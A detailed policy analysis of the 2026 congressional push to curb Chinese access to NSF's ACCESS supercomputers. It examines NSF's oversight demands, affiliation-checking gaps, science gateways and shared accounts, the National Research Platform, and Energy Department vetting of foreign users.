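The House Select Committee on China (2026), also known as the Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to NSF on January 15 and released the letter on January 20. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, urged NSF to revoke access for all Chinese entities, but later in the letter said it should "at a minimum" revoke access for entities on US restricted lists.

Moolenaar named the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to China's military, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities, including Beihang, with close ties to the defence industry. He also named the University of Science and Technology of China, which a Chinese defence-industry agency helps administer.

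The committee feared that these institutions could use advanced US chips from inside China without importing them. Its example was ACES, a machine at Texas A&M University with Nvidia H100s. Roy (2026) reported in *House Panel Tells Group to End Chinese Access to Supercomputers* that Moolenaar regarded this as effectively circumventing export controls. Such use would not in itself have violated the controls, because BIS does not treat the remote use of a chip in Texas as an export. This gap in the controls was a reasonable policy concern for the committee.

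The committee asked NSF for three things by February 6:

- a record of all Chinese entities with approved ACCESS login credentials
- a list of those approved to use computing resources, with their projects, allocations and resource providers
- whether any Chinese user had received access while an American was waiting for computing time

The answer to the last question would be hard to interpret, because a Chinese co-author on a US project uses time that ACCESS has awarded to the American PI. The PI could have used that time without the co-author, so the co-author's access did not necessarily delay anyone else. It would be more useful to ask how much of a project's computing its foreign members use, and whether the PI has a real role in the work.

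### What the login menu shows

In its *Letter to the National Science Foundation on Chinese Access to U.S. Supercomputing* (2026), the House Select Committee on China said that its open-source review had identified entities with approved accounts and credentials. The letter's footnote for this claim cites a CILogon page, and its illustration is a screenshot of the menu where users choose their institution. The letter described the institutions as having "ACCESS credentials".

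Because CILogon fills this menu from the login federations, a Chinese university can appear in it without having dealt with ACCESS. The university issues its staff's credentials, so ACCESS can reject them but not revoke them.

Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* describes a separate search of the login page for "China" that returned dozens of academic institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology. This confirms that the committee described the menu correctly, but it is the same kind of evidence as the committee's. eduGAIN includes hundreds of Chinese login servers, so such a search would return many results even if ACCESS had no Chinese users.

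| Record | What it would show | Public evidence about listed Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the login menu | The institution's login server belongs to the network | Yes |
| ACCESS ID | A person from the institution registered | Possibly among the eight users removed by September 2025, whose countries the minutes do not give |
| Project membership | A PI added that person | None |
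| Account on a machine | A resource provider admitted that person | None |
| Job records | That person used the machine | None |

Criticism of the login menu was still fair. ACCESS had barred people associated with Entity List institutions in October, but in January the menu still listed one of the best-known of them. Removing that entry would have made the menu consistent with the rule but done little for security, because ACCESS also offers its own passwords and a determined user could register another way.

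The committee couldn't see ACCESS's user records, and the first two items it requested would have done much to settle the matter. NSF does not appear to have published a reply. ACCESS's minutes of a January 26, 2026, meeting between its coordination office and NSF show that NSF was in discussion with Congress and had asked ACCESS for information. NSF also wanted to know about earlier cases in which users had gone through special approval or appeal procedures involving Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

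There is still no public evidence that anyone from the named universities ran a job on an ACCESS machine. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence that nobody did, because only ACCESS and the resource providers hold the records. ACCESS can search at least some of those records by user, since it later counted how many people with personal email addresses had run jobs in the past year. NSF could have used a similar search to say publicly whether the accounts it closed had ever been active.

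### NSF's demands of February 2026

On February 19 NSF gave ACCESS two weeks to produce plans for overseeing international users. According to ACCESS's minutes of February 24, 2026, the plans had to include at least these measures:

1. The PI declares in every allocation request whether the project will include international users.
2. The PI names them, gives their affiliations and justifies including them.
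3. The PI attests that they are eligible.
4. ACCESS verifies their eligibility before approving the project.
5. The PI recertifies their affiliations and the justification every year.
6. ACCESS sends NSF a list of international users every six months.
7. ACCESS and the resource providers agree on what counts as an active account and make their records match.

The main change is that someone other than the PI has to check. The measures concern where a person works, why the project needs that person and whether the records are accurate. NSF did not ask for an identity document or a REFEDS assurance level.

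Suppose the Turkish doctoral student's supervisor wants to add a chemist at a university in Ankara. Under the old procedure, the chemist would register for an ACCESS ID, the supervisor would add him to the project and the resource provider would open his account. Under the plan in ACCESS's minutes of March 3, 2026, the supervisor could no longer add him directly. She would send ACCESS his name, email address, affiliation and ACCESS ID, along with the reason he was needed. ACCESS would review the request and the resource provider would run its own check, but neither would ask for his passport.

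The student herself would not need this review, because the minutes define an international user as someone who is "exclusively international" and she belongs to a US university. The test therefore depends on a person's institution, not their citizenship.

The plan covers far more people than the committee's letter did. According to the March 3 minutes, the restrictions had previously concerned only certain countries but now applied to all international users, so a physicist in Oxford would go through the same review as one in Harbin. This avoids singling out a nationality and covers staff of listed institutions wherever they live, but most of the paperwork will concern collaborators who are not under suspicion.

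After reading the plan, NSF found the research security measures satisfactory but wanted affiliations recorded down to the sub-unit, according to ACCESS's minutes of March 24, 2026. This is sensible, because a government list may name a laboratory but not its university. NSF also suggested that, in future, a project might not be able to add an international user later if it could meet its goals without that person. Such a rule would make screening easier, but research teams often discover halfway through a project that they need someone else's expertise.

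ACCESS staff may already have been applying a stricter rule than the published one. On January 20, 2026, the day the committee released its letter, the council discussed whether a foreign partner could join a training course at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. ACCESS's minutes record that the partner could attend the lectures and practise on their own computers, but that people "solely at an international institution" could not use ACCESS machines. The published policy allowed PIs to add colleagues abroad, and still did in late May. Either the January rule applied only to training or the programme was giving inconsistent advice.

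### Over 700 international users and about 1,300 personal addresses

According to the March 3 minutes, ACCESS had over 700 international users whose accounts it could disable immediately. That figure is not a count of Chinese users or of people who had broken a rule. The minutes also record that about 1,300 people who had run jobs in the previous year had a Gmail, Hotmail, AOL or Yahoo address. The two groups may overlap, so adding the figures could count some people twice.

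The 1,300 users are the more worrying group for affiliation checks because, five months after ACCESS announced its email rule, it still had no good evidence of where they worked. Many were probably American students who had never updated their profiles, but the minutes give no breakdown. There were also users whose details didn't match any known institution.

Reviewing the 700 international users would be manageable, taking one person about four months if each case took an hour. Identifying them would be harder, because ACCESS would first need reliable affiliations for everyone else.

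The council discussed whether to disable accounts at once or warn people first. According to the minutes, an annual email check would be difficult to defend if a newspaper wrote about it. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) had made a similar change after two weeks of publicity and received only about ten support requests from users with immediate problems. The council approved the plan on condition that ACCESS start removing users with non-institutional addresses immediately.

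According to ACCESS's minutes of March 17, 2026, the programme would email users a week's notice, send a reminder and then close their accounts. The coordination office's minutes of March 25 give April 6 as the planned start date. The council's minutes of April 7 list an update on the account clean-up but record no discussion of it, so it isn't clear how many people lost their accounts.

Small colleges may bear much of the burden. The March 17 minutes record complaints that some colleges can't use their own logins because they don't belong to Internet2, which charges a fee. Their students can use an ACCESS password instead, but one person called registering a class of 30 this way a "nightmare". Some resource providers also require a second account with them, and students don't understand why. ACCESS's predecessor, XSEDE, created accounts for users and offered a single sign-on, but ACCESS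 had no funding for this.

### Where affiliation checks fail

#### Visitors and people who move

An institutional email address is better evidence than a Gmail address, but it can be out of date. According to the March 3 minutes, many international people have University of Illinois addresses that last a long time, and the council treated this as a known risk. A visiting scholar who returns to a university abroad can keep the Illinois address and still look like an American user.

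The Italian scholar on leave from Beihang has an email address from his US host, so he isn't "exclusively international" and his PI might not declare him. But he works for an institution on the Entity List, and the rules are meant to catch such affiliations. An Oxford physicist with an Oxford address, by contrast, would face a full review. It would be better to ask the PI whether a user has any current post outside the United States, since that would include the Italian scholar.

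People who change jobs create a similar problem. A postdoctoral researcher might join a project while at a US university and then move to a foreign one. The council expected to catch such moves when projects came up for renewal, so she could keep her account for months after moving. ACCESS could ask the US university to confirm her affiliation at each login, as the federations already allow, but this wouldn't help if she used an ACCESS password or if the university still listed her as a member.

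#### Institution names

According to the February 24 minutes, ACCESS checked institutions by hand against the CSL, which combines several of the government's restricted-party lists. Staff questioned how accurately they could match institution names across lists. Beihang, for example, has two English names, and recording sub-units multiplies the possible spellings.

If the software requires an exact match, it will miss a listed laboratory that appears under a slightly different name, but if it accepts loose matches, it may flag someone at an unlisted university with a similar name. A shared set of institution identifiers would help if someone linked the government lists to it. The minutes record a suggestion that NSF certify a list of allowed institutions, which would give ACCESS a clear answer but require NSF to update the list for every merger, renaming and new college.

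#### Accounts opened outside ACCESS

Resource providers can open accounts without going through ACCESS. They keep some computing time for their own use, and the people who receive it are called discretionary users. According to the March 3 minutes, ACCESS can tell providers not to add users to its projects independently but can't stop them.

Such accounts can leave ACCESS with usage records it can't link to a known person. Some providers send usage data only after jobs have run, so a mismatch may be found too late to prevent anything. TACC had started a nightly comparison to find mismatches and report them to ACCESS. This is probably the most useful technical measure in the minutes, because it could reveal an unrecognised account within a day, regardless of what the user had entered on a form. ACCESS and the providers would first need the shared definition of an active account that NSF had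 asked for, and they had almost agreed on one by mid-March.

Science gateways, which run jobs for many people through one account, were outside the plan for the time being.

### Who answers for a user

The March 3 minutes record two opposing views on who is responsible for bad users. One was that the government would hold ACCESS responsible even if a resource provider had admitted the user, and might ask why it should fund a programme that couldn't control its systems. The other was that ACCESS has no systems to control, and that the resource providers have to do their own vetting because NSF paid them for the machines.

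Both views have some basis in NSF's instructions. NSF told providers to keep people on certain lists away from their equipment, and told ACCESS to build an approval process for all international users. According to the minutes, the two sets of instructions differed slightly and a single common list was not feasible. NSF could have avoided some of the confusion by giving everyone the same definition of an ineligible user.

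The resource provider should have the final say on who uses its machine because only it can keep someone off. ACCESS is better placed to keep a shared record, since it sees projects that use several machines. If one provider finds that a user works for a listed institution, ACCESS can warn the others.

According to the February 24 minutes, providers should not assume that ACCESS has cleared a user. A second check adds little if it compares the same self-reported affiliation with the same list as the first, because an error in the user's profile would get past both. It is more useful if it draws on different evidence, such as publications or an employment record.

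The PI's own university has much of that evidence but no clear role in the procedure. NSF told resource providers to work with their research security offices, but a provider's office in Texas may know nothing about a visitor to a laboratory in Ohio. Requiring the Ohio university to countersign the PI's attestation would add a check by an institution with better records and less stake in getting the new user started. It would also slow down small projects, so it may be worth requiring only for users who currently hold a post abroad.

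### The May statement and the July framework

The House Select Committee on China said it was satisfied in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing*, a statement of May 5, 2026. It announced that NSF had identified "a number of ineligible users" after hearing from the committee and had immediately terminated their accounts. The committee also welcomed the new disclosure rules, certifications and six-monthly reviews.

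This is the best public evidence that the committee's intervention led to the removal of users. But the committee did not say how many there were, name any institutions or mention whether the users had run jobs. "Ineligible" could mean that they worked for a Chinese military university, or merely that they had a personal email address. It is also unclear whether the terminated accounts included the eight that ACCESS had removed in September, before the letter.

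The committee can fairly claim to have sped up the reforms. ACCESS was already enforcing earlier rules that came from NSF's own research security work. But NSF made its much broader demands five weeks after the date of the letter, and the minutes show that worry about public criticism influenced the council's decision to remove users with personal addresses quickly.

The new framework took longer. ACCESS's minutes of July 21, 2026 give the end of that month as the target for putting it into production. It is unclear whether ACCESS met that target. The minutes of an August 17 meeting between the coordination office and NSF list no urgent problems and don't mention the framework, but they are too brief to show whether it had launched.

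By then ACCESS also had to prepare for NSF's ban on collaboration with restricted entities. The ban extends to those entities' employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). ACCESS's minutes of July 14, 2026 show that NSF warned the ban would affect the programme from October 1 and advised letting universities interpret the rules. That advice is consistent with the universities' legal responsibility, but two universities could treat the same visiting scholar differently on the same machine.

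### Whether to exclude all Chinese institutions

Moolenaar's broader request was to remove every Chinese entity, listed or not. ACCESS's difficulties are a good argument for this, because a rule that depends on fine distinctions between Chinese laboratories will sometimes fail if staff can't reliably match institution names or tell when someone has changed jobs. ACCESS time is also a scarce public resource funded by American taxpayers, so a foreign researcher has a weaker claim to it than to a commercial cloud account, and the March 3 minutes include the remark that nobody is owed access.

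A broad exclusion of Chinese institutions would mostly affect people who openly gave a Chinese affiliation. It wouldn't catch a Beihang employee with an Illinois address, or a user with a Gmail address and no verified employer. Someone trying to hide a military connection would register in one of those ways. Better records would help detect both, whether or not ACCESS also adopted the exclusion.

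Excluded co-authors may also continue to benefit from the machines. A chemist in Shanghai could send input files to a student in the United States, who would run the jobs and return the results. The student might refuse a suspicious request. But if she ran the jobs, the records would show only her name, so investigators would know less about who had asked for the work than if the chemist had his own account.

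I think the stronger case is for excluding listed institutions, as the rules already do, and reviewing other foreign users individually. A broader exclusion would be easier to justify if ACCESS still can't make its records match those of the resource providers after the reforms.

NSF could make the dispute easier to judge by publishing totals from its six-monthly reviews, without naming anyone. The most useful figures would be how many international users there are from each country, how many were removed because of a listed affiliation, and how many of those had run jobs.

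## Shared accounts, science gateways and classes

ACCESS's new review of foreign users covers people who have ACCESS accounts, but many people run jobs on ACCESS machines without one, through science gateways, which are websites that run many people's jobs through one account. ACCESS's *Gateways for PIs*, a guide from around the programme's launch in 2022, says that more users run jobs through gateways than by logging in. Classes and laboratories share accounts too. In each case the computing centre knows which account ran a job, and someone else knows, or should know, which person requested it.

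### Who knows the person behind the account

| Arrangement | What the machine's operator sees | What the intermediary can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's community account | The gateway's account name and a job number | The user's registration details and login records |
| Class allocation | Each student's account, or a numbered temporary account | The class list, and who had which number |
| Hosted notebook service | A program running in the teacher's share of the machine, usually labelled with a username | The university login behind the username |
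| Laboratory's common login | One person's name on every job | Perhaps only the members' recollections |
| University cloud account with sub-accounts | The sub-account, and a username if each person has a separate login | The person's name, status and enrolment or employment record |

A community account is a Unix account that a centre creates for a single gateway, according to ACCESS's *Request Science Gateway Community Accounts*. The gateway's users therefore don't need to create ACCESS accounts. The centre can restrict what the account may run, and ACCESS makes the gateway's PI responsible for monitoring its use.

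When a laboratory shares one login, it is much harder to trace who ran a job. ACCESS forbids sharing personal accounts, but a professor might still give her password to five students. Every job then appears in the records under her name, with no sign to an investigator that the account is shared. To remove one student's access, she has to change the password for everyone.

A university can set up its master cloud account so that activity is easy to trace. On AWS, for example, it can give each research group a sub-account with its own activity log, and block one group without affecting the others. The log identifies individuals only if they have separate logins. AWS's default event history goes back 90 days, so a university that wants older records must store them itself.

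### How a gateway attaches a name to a job

Suppose the Turkish doctoral student uses a chemistry gateway. The reporting system has five steps, according to ACCESS's *Gateway Documentation for submitting Gateway Attributes* and Chourasia, in *XSEDE Gateway attributes submission*, a 2019 presentation on the version that ACCESS inherited:

1. She signs in to the gateway and requests a simulation.
2. The gateway submits the job under its community account, and the supercomputer returns a job number.
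3. The gateway sends ACCESS the job number, the machine's name, the time and an identifier for the student, which can be her name, email address or gateway username.
4. The computing centre separately reports the job number, the community account and the computing time used.
5. ACCESS matches the two reports by job number.

The gateway sends the identifier after it submits the job, so the centre can't use it to refuse the user. Tracing the identifier to a person also depends on the gateway's records. An investigator who finds the username "jdoe" must ask the gateway's operators who that is, and they may not know if the gateway accepts any email address.

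*TeraGrid Science Gateways*, by Shelmire, Basney and colleagues, describes an earlier design, for the national programme of the time, that would have let the centre block one person. The gateway attached the user's username, email address, internet address and login time to each request, and the centre could read these details before it started the job. Centres wanted this ability mainly for nights and weekends, when a gateway's staff might not be available.

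*TeraGrid Science Gateway AAAA Model*, by Basney, Welch and Wilkins-Diehr, reports that 7 of 16 active gateways had made the necessary changes by May 2010. It also reports that no centre had needed to block an individual user. The few security incidents had affected whole gateways, whose operators were generally willing to lose access temporarily in an emergency. The developers therefore dropped individual blocking from later versions but kept the records, which NSF wanted to use to count users.

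This is good evidence that blocking individual users wasn't worthwhile for 16 gateways that each offered a limited set of scientific programs. It is weaker evidence about a notebook service where hundreds of students write their own code, because one student can cause trouble there without breaking into anything.

Today the gateway has to block individual users. Indiana University's archived *Security and accounting requirements and recommendations for XSEDE Science Gateways* lists a user registry, a log and the ability to restrict one user's jobs. In its *Science Gateway Registration*, ACCESS also asks each gateway to register a contact for security problems and improper use. If the contact doesn't answer, the centre may have to disable the community account, cutting off everyone who uses it.

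ACCESS requires all gateways that run jobs on its machines to report their users, but there seems to be no current public count of how many do. The job-running software for Galaxy, a widely used data-analysis platform, can call the older reporting script whenever it submits a job, as a copy of the code at ORNL shows. *Science Gateway Security Recommendations* (Basney and Welch, 2013) names CIPRES, a gateway for evolutionary biology, as one that manages its own users behind a community account. It says that such gateways may send details of individual users to the centre, but it doesn't say whether CIPRES did.

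The retention period for these records is also unclear. ACCESS's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives none and leaves data held by gateways to the gateways' own rules. In 2019 the reporting system deleted entries that matched no job after a few weeks, so a wrong job number could destroy the link between a job and a person. EGI, a European federation of computing centres, deletes or anonymises usage records and logs from its accounting portal within 18 months. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required retention for at least two years. A centre that relies on a gateway should agree on a retention period with it in advance, because an investigation may start long after the job has finished.

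### Why ACCESS left gateways out of its review

When NSF demanded closer oversight of international users in February 2026, ACCESS's cybersecurity staff were concerned that some gateways are open to the public and may not be able to map jobs to people, according to ACCESS's minutes of February 24. ACCESS might have to close those gateways or make every user register and run jobs under their own account, which "arguably defeats the purpose of such gateways". The council left gateways out of scope for now because their users have no direct access to the machines.

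This reason is persuasive for some risks. Someone who can only change the settings of a chemistry program will find it hard to attack other networks from the supercomputer. But they still use its processors, and Congress was worried that Chinese military universities could obtain American computing power. A researcher at a listed university might obtain it through a public gateway without any PI adding them to a project.

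Mapping every job to a person wouldn't fully solve this problem, because NSF wanted to know where international users work and the gateway report has no field for affiliation. Gateways could collect most of this information by requiring a university login, without making anyone register with ACCESS, but they would lose some members of the public and students at colleges outside the login federations.

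### The National Research Platform

The National Research Platform (NRP) gives classes shared access to hardware contributed by universities and colleges. A team led by UC San Diego, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and a Massachusetts computing centre runs the hardware as one cluster, which had more than 430 servers and 1,400 GPUs in February 2026, according to the NRP's *Intro to NRP*. In *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education*, Apon (2026) counts 84 host organisations and 15 classes from the NAIRR pilot, including one at Berkeley with 122 students. CENIC, California's research and education network, reported an earlier count of more than 2,500 students on over 70 courses who had used the platform.

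National Research Platform users sign in through CILogon, normally with a university account. The platform's *Getting Started with NRP Nautilus* tells people whose institution is missing from the menu to try Microsoft, then Google or GitHub. The steps it lists don't mention identity documents or assurance levels, though a user's university may already have checked their passport.

A new user of the National Research Platform must accept its rules and then join a "namespace", a group with its own area on the cluster. Faculty, researchers and postdocs can ask to administer a namespace, while students must ask their supervisor to add them. At Case Western Reserve University, course instructors can get a namespace and add their own students. The platform has been extending this delegation to whole universities, whose administrators can manage the laboratories and projects below them, much as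 a university manages cloud sub-accounts.

A teacher can also set up a notebook hub, a website where students write and run code in their browsers. Wuerthwein, in *AI Infrastructure for All*, counted 46 community-run hubs on the National Research Platform (NRP) in 2026. Anyone with a valid university ID can use the University of Oklahoma's hub without requesting an account, according to OU Libraries. NRP's *Deploy JupyterHub* tells teachers to limit sign-in to named institutions or users, and warns that NRP may lock the namespace of a hub that anyone can enter.

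The usual notebook software puts the username in the name of each student's running program, so National Research Platform (NRP) staff should be able to stop one student's work. But some penalties apply to the whole group. Under the NRP's *Cluster Policies*, a namespace that persistently requests more computing than it uses risks a ban, so a few careless students could cause a class to lose access.

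### Registration, records or limits

Registering every user gives the centre someone to contact, block or compare with restricted-party lists. Unless it also checks documents, though, the centre learns little beyond what the user typed. Checking every user's documents soon becomes unmanageable. Wuerthwein hopes that NRP will eventually serve a million students a year and suggests that a yearly fee of $10 each could sustain it. At the 20 minutes per customer that BIS estimated for its cloud proposal, checking a million students would take about 333,000 hours, or roughly 170 full-time staff for a year. California's community colleges also give computing accounts to high-school students, so some of the million may be in high school and may have no passport or driving licence.

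Another remedy is to let the gateway, teacher or university keep the records and produce them when the centre asks. This costs much less and keeps personal details away from organisations that rarely need them. It fails if the intermediary has lost the records or never had them. A centre can find this out early by picking a few old jobs at random and asking who ran them. EGI's *Applications on Demand Service* went further and required gateways to pass on a traceable credential for each user. Neither approach keeps out a user from a listed institution unless someone also checks affiliations.

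The centre can instead limit what people may run before they identify themselves. EGI's policy for web portals has four classes, which Groep (2014), in *Serving a variety of users with differentiated security levels*, matches with different identity requirements:

| Portal class | What the user controls | What the portal needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| One-click | Nothing except starting the job | No identity, but the portal keeps internet addresses |
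| Parameter | Settings from a fixed list, with input that the portal has vetted | A verified email address or a pseudonym, and that the user is human |
| Data processing | The same settings, with the user's own data | An identified user, for example one with a university login |
| Job management | The program, settings and data | A strong credential in the user's name |

This scale is sensible for gateways, because the user of a one-click portal can do very little harm. It suits notebooks badly, because they are meant for students to write their own programs, which puts them in the class with the strictest requirement. A teacher can still limit a notebook's processors, running time and internet connections, but this only reduces the damage a malicious program can do and doesn't stop a student from running one. Groep also warns against mixing risk levels on one cluster, because an incident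 could spread from a lightly checked service to a sensitive one.

NRP already applies some limits of this kind. People with an InCommon login can use its AI chat service without a separate account, but groups that want A100s, which are among its more powerful GPUs, must submit a request.

### A class of 200 students

Suppose a university teaches machine learning to 200 students on a notebook hub. Of these, 180 sign in with university accounts. The other 20 attend a community college outside the login federation and use Google accounts. Late in the course, 15 of the university's students start projects that need powerful GPUs.

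Count one check each time a person examines evidence about one student:

| Remedy | New checks | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Register everyone with an identity document | 200 | About 67 hours in total, at 20 minutes each |
| Keep records for use on request | 20 | A trial lookup, then one lookup per incident |
| Limit unregistered users | 15 | One review of the exercises and the hub's limits |
| Keep records and limit unregistered users | 35 | Both of the above |

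Under the records remedy, the teacher checks the 20 Google addresses against the college's class list. The other 180 students need no new check because the university already checked them at enrolment. Under the limits remedy, only the 15 students with large projects register, and the centre may be unable to name the other 185.

These totals depend on the class. If all 200 students needed powerful GPUs, the limits remedy would require as many checks as universal registration. The records remedy would need no new checks if the community college joined the federation. A foreign student at the university faces no extra step under the records remedy, but a document check might reject her passport.

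I would combine records and limits for this class. If a student's program started attacking another network at night, the centre could use the username to stop it and ask the university for the student's name in the morning. Registering all 200 students would let the centre find the name a few hours sooner, but would require 165 more checks. None of these measures would identify a student who had borrowed a classmate's password, though the hub's record of internet addresses might.

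## Direct checks at the US Energy Department's supercomputers

The US Energy Department owns large supercomputers at its Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories. Academic researchers use them for much the same work as ACCESS machines, but each laboratory vets its own users before they can log in. A departmental order adds a security review for people who aren't US citizens. Foreign researchers bear most of the burden of this system, and the department publishes very little about how heavy it is.

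### From project award to login

Suppose the Turkish doctoral student's supervisor wins computing time at Argonne, in Illinois. The student still needs a login. ALCF's *What you need to do*, a guide from Argonne's computing centre, and the form that users sign set out most of the remaining steps:

1. Her university signs a user agreement with Argonne, unless it already has one.
2. She signs Argonne National Laboratory's *Acknowledgement*, which binds her to that agreement, including its terms on intellectual property.
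3. She enters her legal name, email address, employer, work address and citizenship, and selects her supervisor's project.
4. As a foreign national, she also supplies her passport number, US immigration papers and a CV, and completes an access request called ANL-593.
5. Her supervisor approves the account as PI, and Argonne's staff then process it.
6. She logs in with a passcode from a physical or mobile token.

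An American classmate would skip the fourth step and wouldn't need an identity document for any of the others. Argonne gives no separate instructions for a collaborator abroad who has no US immigration papers.

The other two laboratories follow different procedures. Some details for Oak Ridge and Berkeley come from pages archived between 2013 and 2020 and may have changed.

| Stage | Argonne | Oak Ridge | Berkeley (NERSC) |
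|---|---|---|---|
| Home institution's agreement | Yes | Yes, for non-proprietary work | Only for some projects, such as those without federal funding |
| Order of approval | PI first, then staff | PI approval, plus identity proofing for token holders | Staff vet the organisation and the user, then the PI approves |
| Identity evidence | Passport number, immigration papers and CV from non-citizens | Check by a notary or on a video call, for certain resources | Staff verify identity but don't publish how |
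| Login | Token | Token for "Moderate" accounts, password for "Open" ones | Password and a second factor |
| Renewal | Every year | Every year | Depends on membership of an active project |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has the clearest identity proofing. Under its *Instructions for completing the Notary Token Verification Form*, a notary confirms the applicant's identity and that they have the token before the laboratory activates it. The laboratory keeps a record of the identity documents and may disclose it to investigators. By 2020, new users could book a video call for identity proofing, according to OLCF's *Overview*. Either method ties the token to a particular person, which a passport number typed into a form doesn't do.

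At Berkeley's computing centre, NERSC, staff finish vetting the user before they ask the PI for approval. NERSC's *Account Policies* put the usual time at less than a week. The user then has 24 hours to follow a link and set a password, according to NERSC.

The department has no shared system for managing identities, so someone who wants to use all three centres has to apply three times (Cross-Facility Workflows, *Identity Management*). Security approval doesn't carry over either, and Berkeley Lab (2026) warns that another laboratory may refuse someone it has approved, and vice versa.

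#### Renewal and shared logins

Argonne accounts expire after a year unless the PI or a staff member renews them. ALCF's *Account Sponsorship Retention Policy* gives foreign nationals a second expiry date, which depends on their ANL-593 paperwork. At NERSC, a user with no active project when a new allocation year begins can still log in for 14 days but can't run jobs, and then has 60 days to retrieve data.

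These checks do not promptly alert a laboratory when a student leaves her university. Argonne's form makes her responsible for reporting it, and at NERSC the PI can remove her at any time but may forget. The direct model is therefore most reliable on the day the account opens. Having her university confirm her status at each login would help, as it would for ACCESS.

Argonne's May 2026 terms ban group accounts and token sharing (ALCF, 2026). NERSC disables the account of any user who shares a password, and will consider restoring access only after the principal investigator explains in writing what happened.

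### The order on foreign nationals

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), known as Order 142.3C, contains the department's rules on foreign nationals. On March 31, 2026, it replaced Order 142.3B, which had been in place for five years. The new order binds the contractors that run the laboratories through their contracts, so older terms can remain in force until the department amends a contract. Berkeley Lab already cites the new order.

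Under the order, a foreign national is anyone without US citizenship or nationality. This includes green-card holders, whom the export control rules don't treat as foreign, but not dual citizens with a US passport. The order also defines a person's country broadly, so someone counts as a national of China if they were born there, hold its citizenship, work for a Chinese organisation or represent one. The Shanghai-born Canadian who is Canadian for deemed export purposes would therefore count as Chinese here, and so would the Italian scholar on leave from Beihang. The order doesn't cover the American professor with a second post at Beihang.

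If a person has ties to several countries, the strictest category applies. For non-sensitive research at a computing centre like these, the categories work roughly as follows:

| Person's ties | Data collected | Check of government records | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country on the department's sensitive list | Contact and passport details, and a CV for researchers | None | Four years |
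| Other designated country on that list | The same | May finish after access begins | Two years |
| Country of risk | Contact and passport details, and a long questionnaire | Must finish first | Two years |
| State sponsor of terrorism | The same questionnaire | Must finish first | Two years |

The records check, which the department calls an "indices check", consists of asking other US agencies whether they hold information on the person. It is valid for two years, and another laboratory can reuse it.

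The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompanied the old order, listed China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries of risk as of February 2022. The department publishes the current list of countries of risk, but Berkeley Lab shares the full list of sensitive countries only with people who have a laboratory email address. The Turkish student might not be able to find out in advance which row of the table applies to her.

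On the questionnaire, applicants give ten years of work history without gaps and name their current supervisor and recent PhD advisers. They also list all their papers and co-authors, the journals they have reviewed for, and their patents. They must disclose any money received in the past seven years from the government of a country of risk, any service in its military or intelligence agencies, and any close relatives who work for that government. A university's login statement couldn't include most of this information. The list of papers also helps reviewers check for undisclosed employers.

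The head of the department's local office normally approves access, but can delegate the decision to the laboratory's director, who can pass it to another employee. Everyone who approves access must be a US citizen. For nationals of state sponsors of terrorism who do not have a green card, the first approval must come from the Secretary of Energy or one of a few senior deputies.

People from countries of risk usually need an under secretary's approval to work on sensitive technologies, but the order exempts research under a user agreement at the department's science facilities outside the nuclear weapons laboratories. A Chinese student's machine-learning project at Argonne would probably be exempt, though she would still have to wait for the records check. Under the old order, a laboratory could often let someone like her start once it had requested the check, but in late 2025 the department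 began to require most approvals before access.

### Users who never visit

The order covers purely remote users, because it defines an access request to include remote access to the department's information or technology, and technology to include the use of scientific equipment. The main exemption for open science applies to information that researchers will publish. Running jobs on a supercomputer is more than receiving information, so a remote user probably can't rely on that exemption just because the results will be public.

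The laboratories apply this in different ways. Argonne requires all non-citizens to obtain authorisation before they use its machines, according to ALCF's *Request an account*. Berkeley Lab treats off-site users differently depending on the systems and information they want to use. NERSC's *Appropriate Use Policy* generally permits foreign nationals to use its machines from the United States or abroad, but warns that US rules may exclude citizens of sanctioned countries, affiliates of restricted organisations and certain individuals. Oak Ridge already had a separate "cyber-only" approval for foreign nationals in 2008, according to NCCS, its computing division.

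The chemist in Ankara from the ACCESS example would therefore know that he needs Argonne's authorisation, but at Berkeley he would have to ask whether he needs it. The extra paperwork at Argonne would mean that someone other than his American co-author looks at his background.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Information Technology Access Agreement* (2024), which its supercomputer users must accept, bans connecting from a "country of concern" with a device that the laboratory doesn't own. It also bans unapproved VPNs that hide what a user is doing. If China counts as a country of concern, a Chinese student home for the winter break couldn't run jobs from her own laptop, even with full approval.

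### Argonne's certification

Argonne's users certify that they are "not employed by or receiving support from" any person or organisation on the Consolidated Screening List (CSL), which ACCESS staff also used to check institutions. Support includes pay, grants, scholarships, appointments, sabbaticals, travel and speaking fees, whether the user receives them now or expects them later.

This wording is much clearer than the rule that ACCESS users must not be "associated with" a listed party. The Italian scholar couldn't honestly sign while Beihang employs him. A chemist couldn't sign either if Beihang has promised to pay for a flight to a conference next month, but one who received a speaking fee from Beihang last year and expects nothing more could. Writing a paper with a Beihang colleague doesn't count as support. The certification applies regardless of nationality, so it also covers the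 American professor, whom the departmental order doesn't cover.

This affiliation test, like others, depends on honest answers. Argonne can compare a foreign user's answer with their CV, which the order requires them to certify as accurate under threat of criminal penalties. Argonne doesn't collect a CV from the American professor under the order, so a false answer from her would be harder to detect.

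### The cost in time, refusals and staff

Processing time is the only one of these costs with published figures, and most of them don't separate computing accounts from other access:

- The order recommends submitting a request 45 days in advance if the records check must finish first.
- Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days for people with ties to countries on the sensitive list, has seen reviews take almost that long, and doesn't offer a faster route.
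- Berkeley Lab needs about 21 days to process visit requests for other foreign nationals.
- Oak Ridge warned in 2008 that approval for remote access could take 15 days or more.

Neither Argonne nor Oak Ridge appears to publish a current processing time for its supercomputer accounts. NERSC estimates that its own vetting of users in general takes less than a week, but it is unclear how many foreign users also need the longer review.

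A doctoral student who joins a three-year project can apply early and lose little time. The delay matters more for short or unplanned work. If a Chinese undergraduate applied on the first day of a ten-week summer project, a 60-day review would leave her ten days to use the machine.

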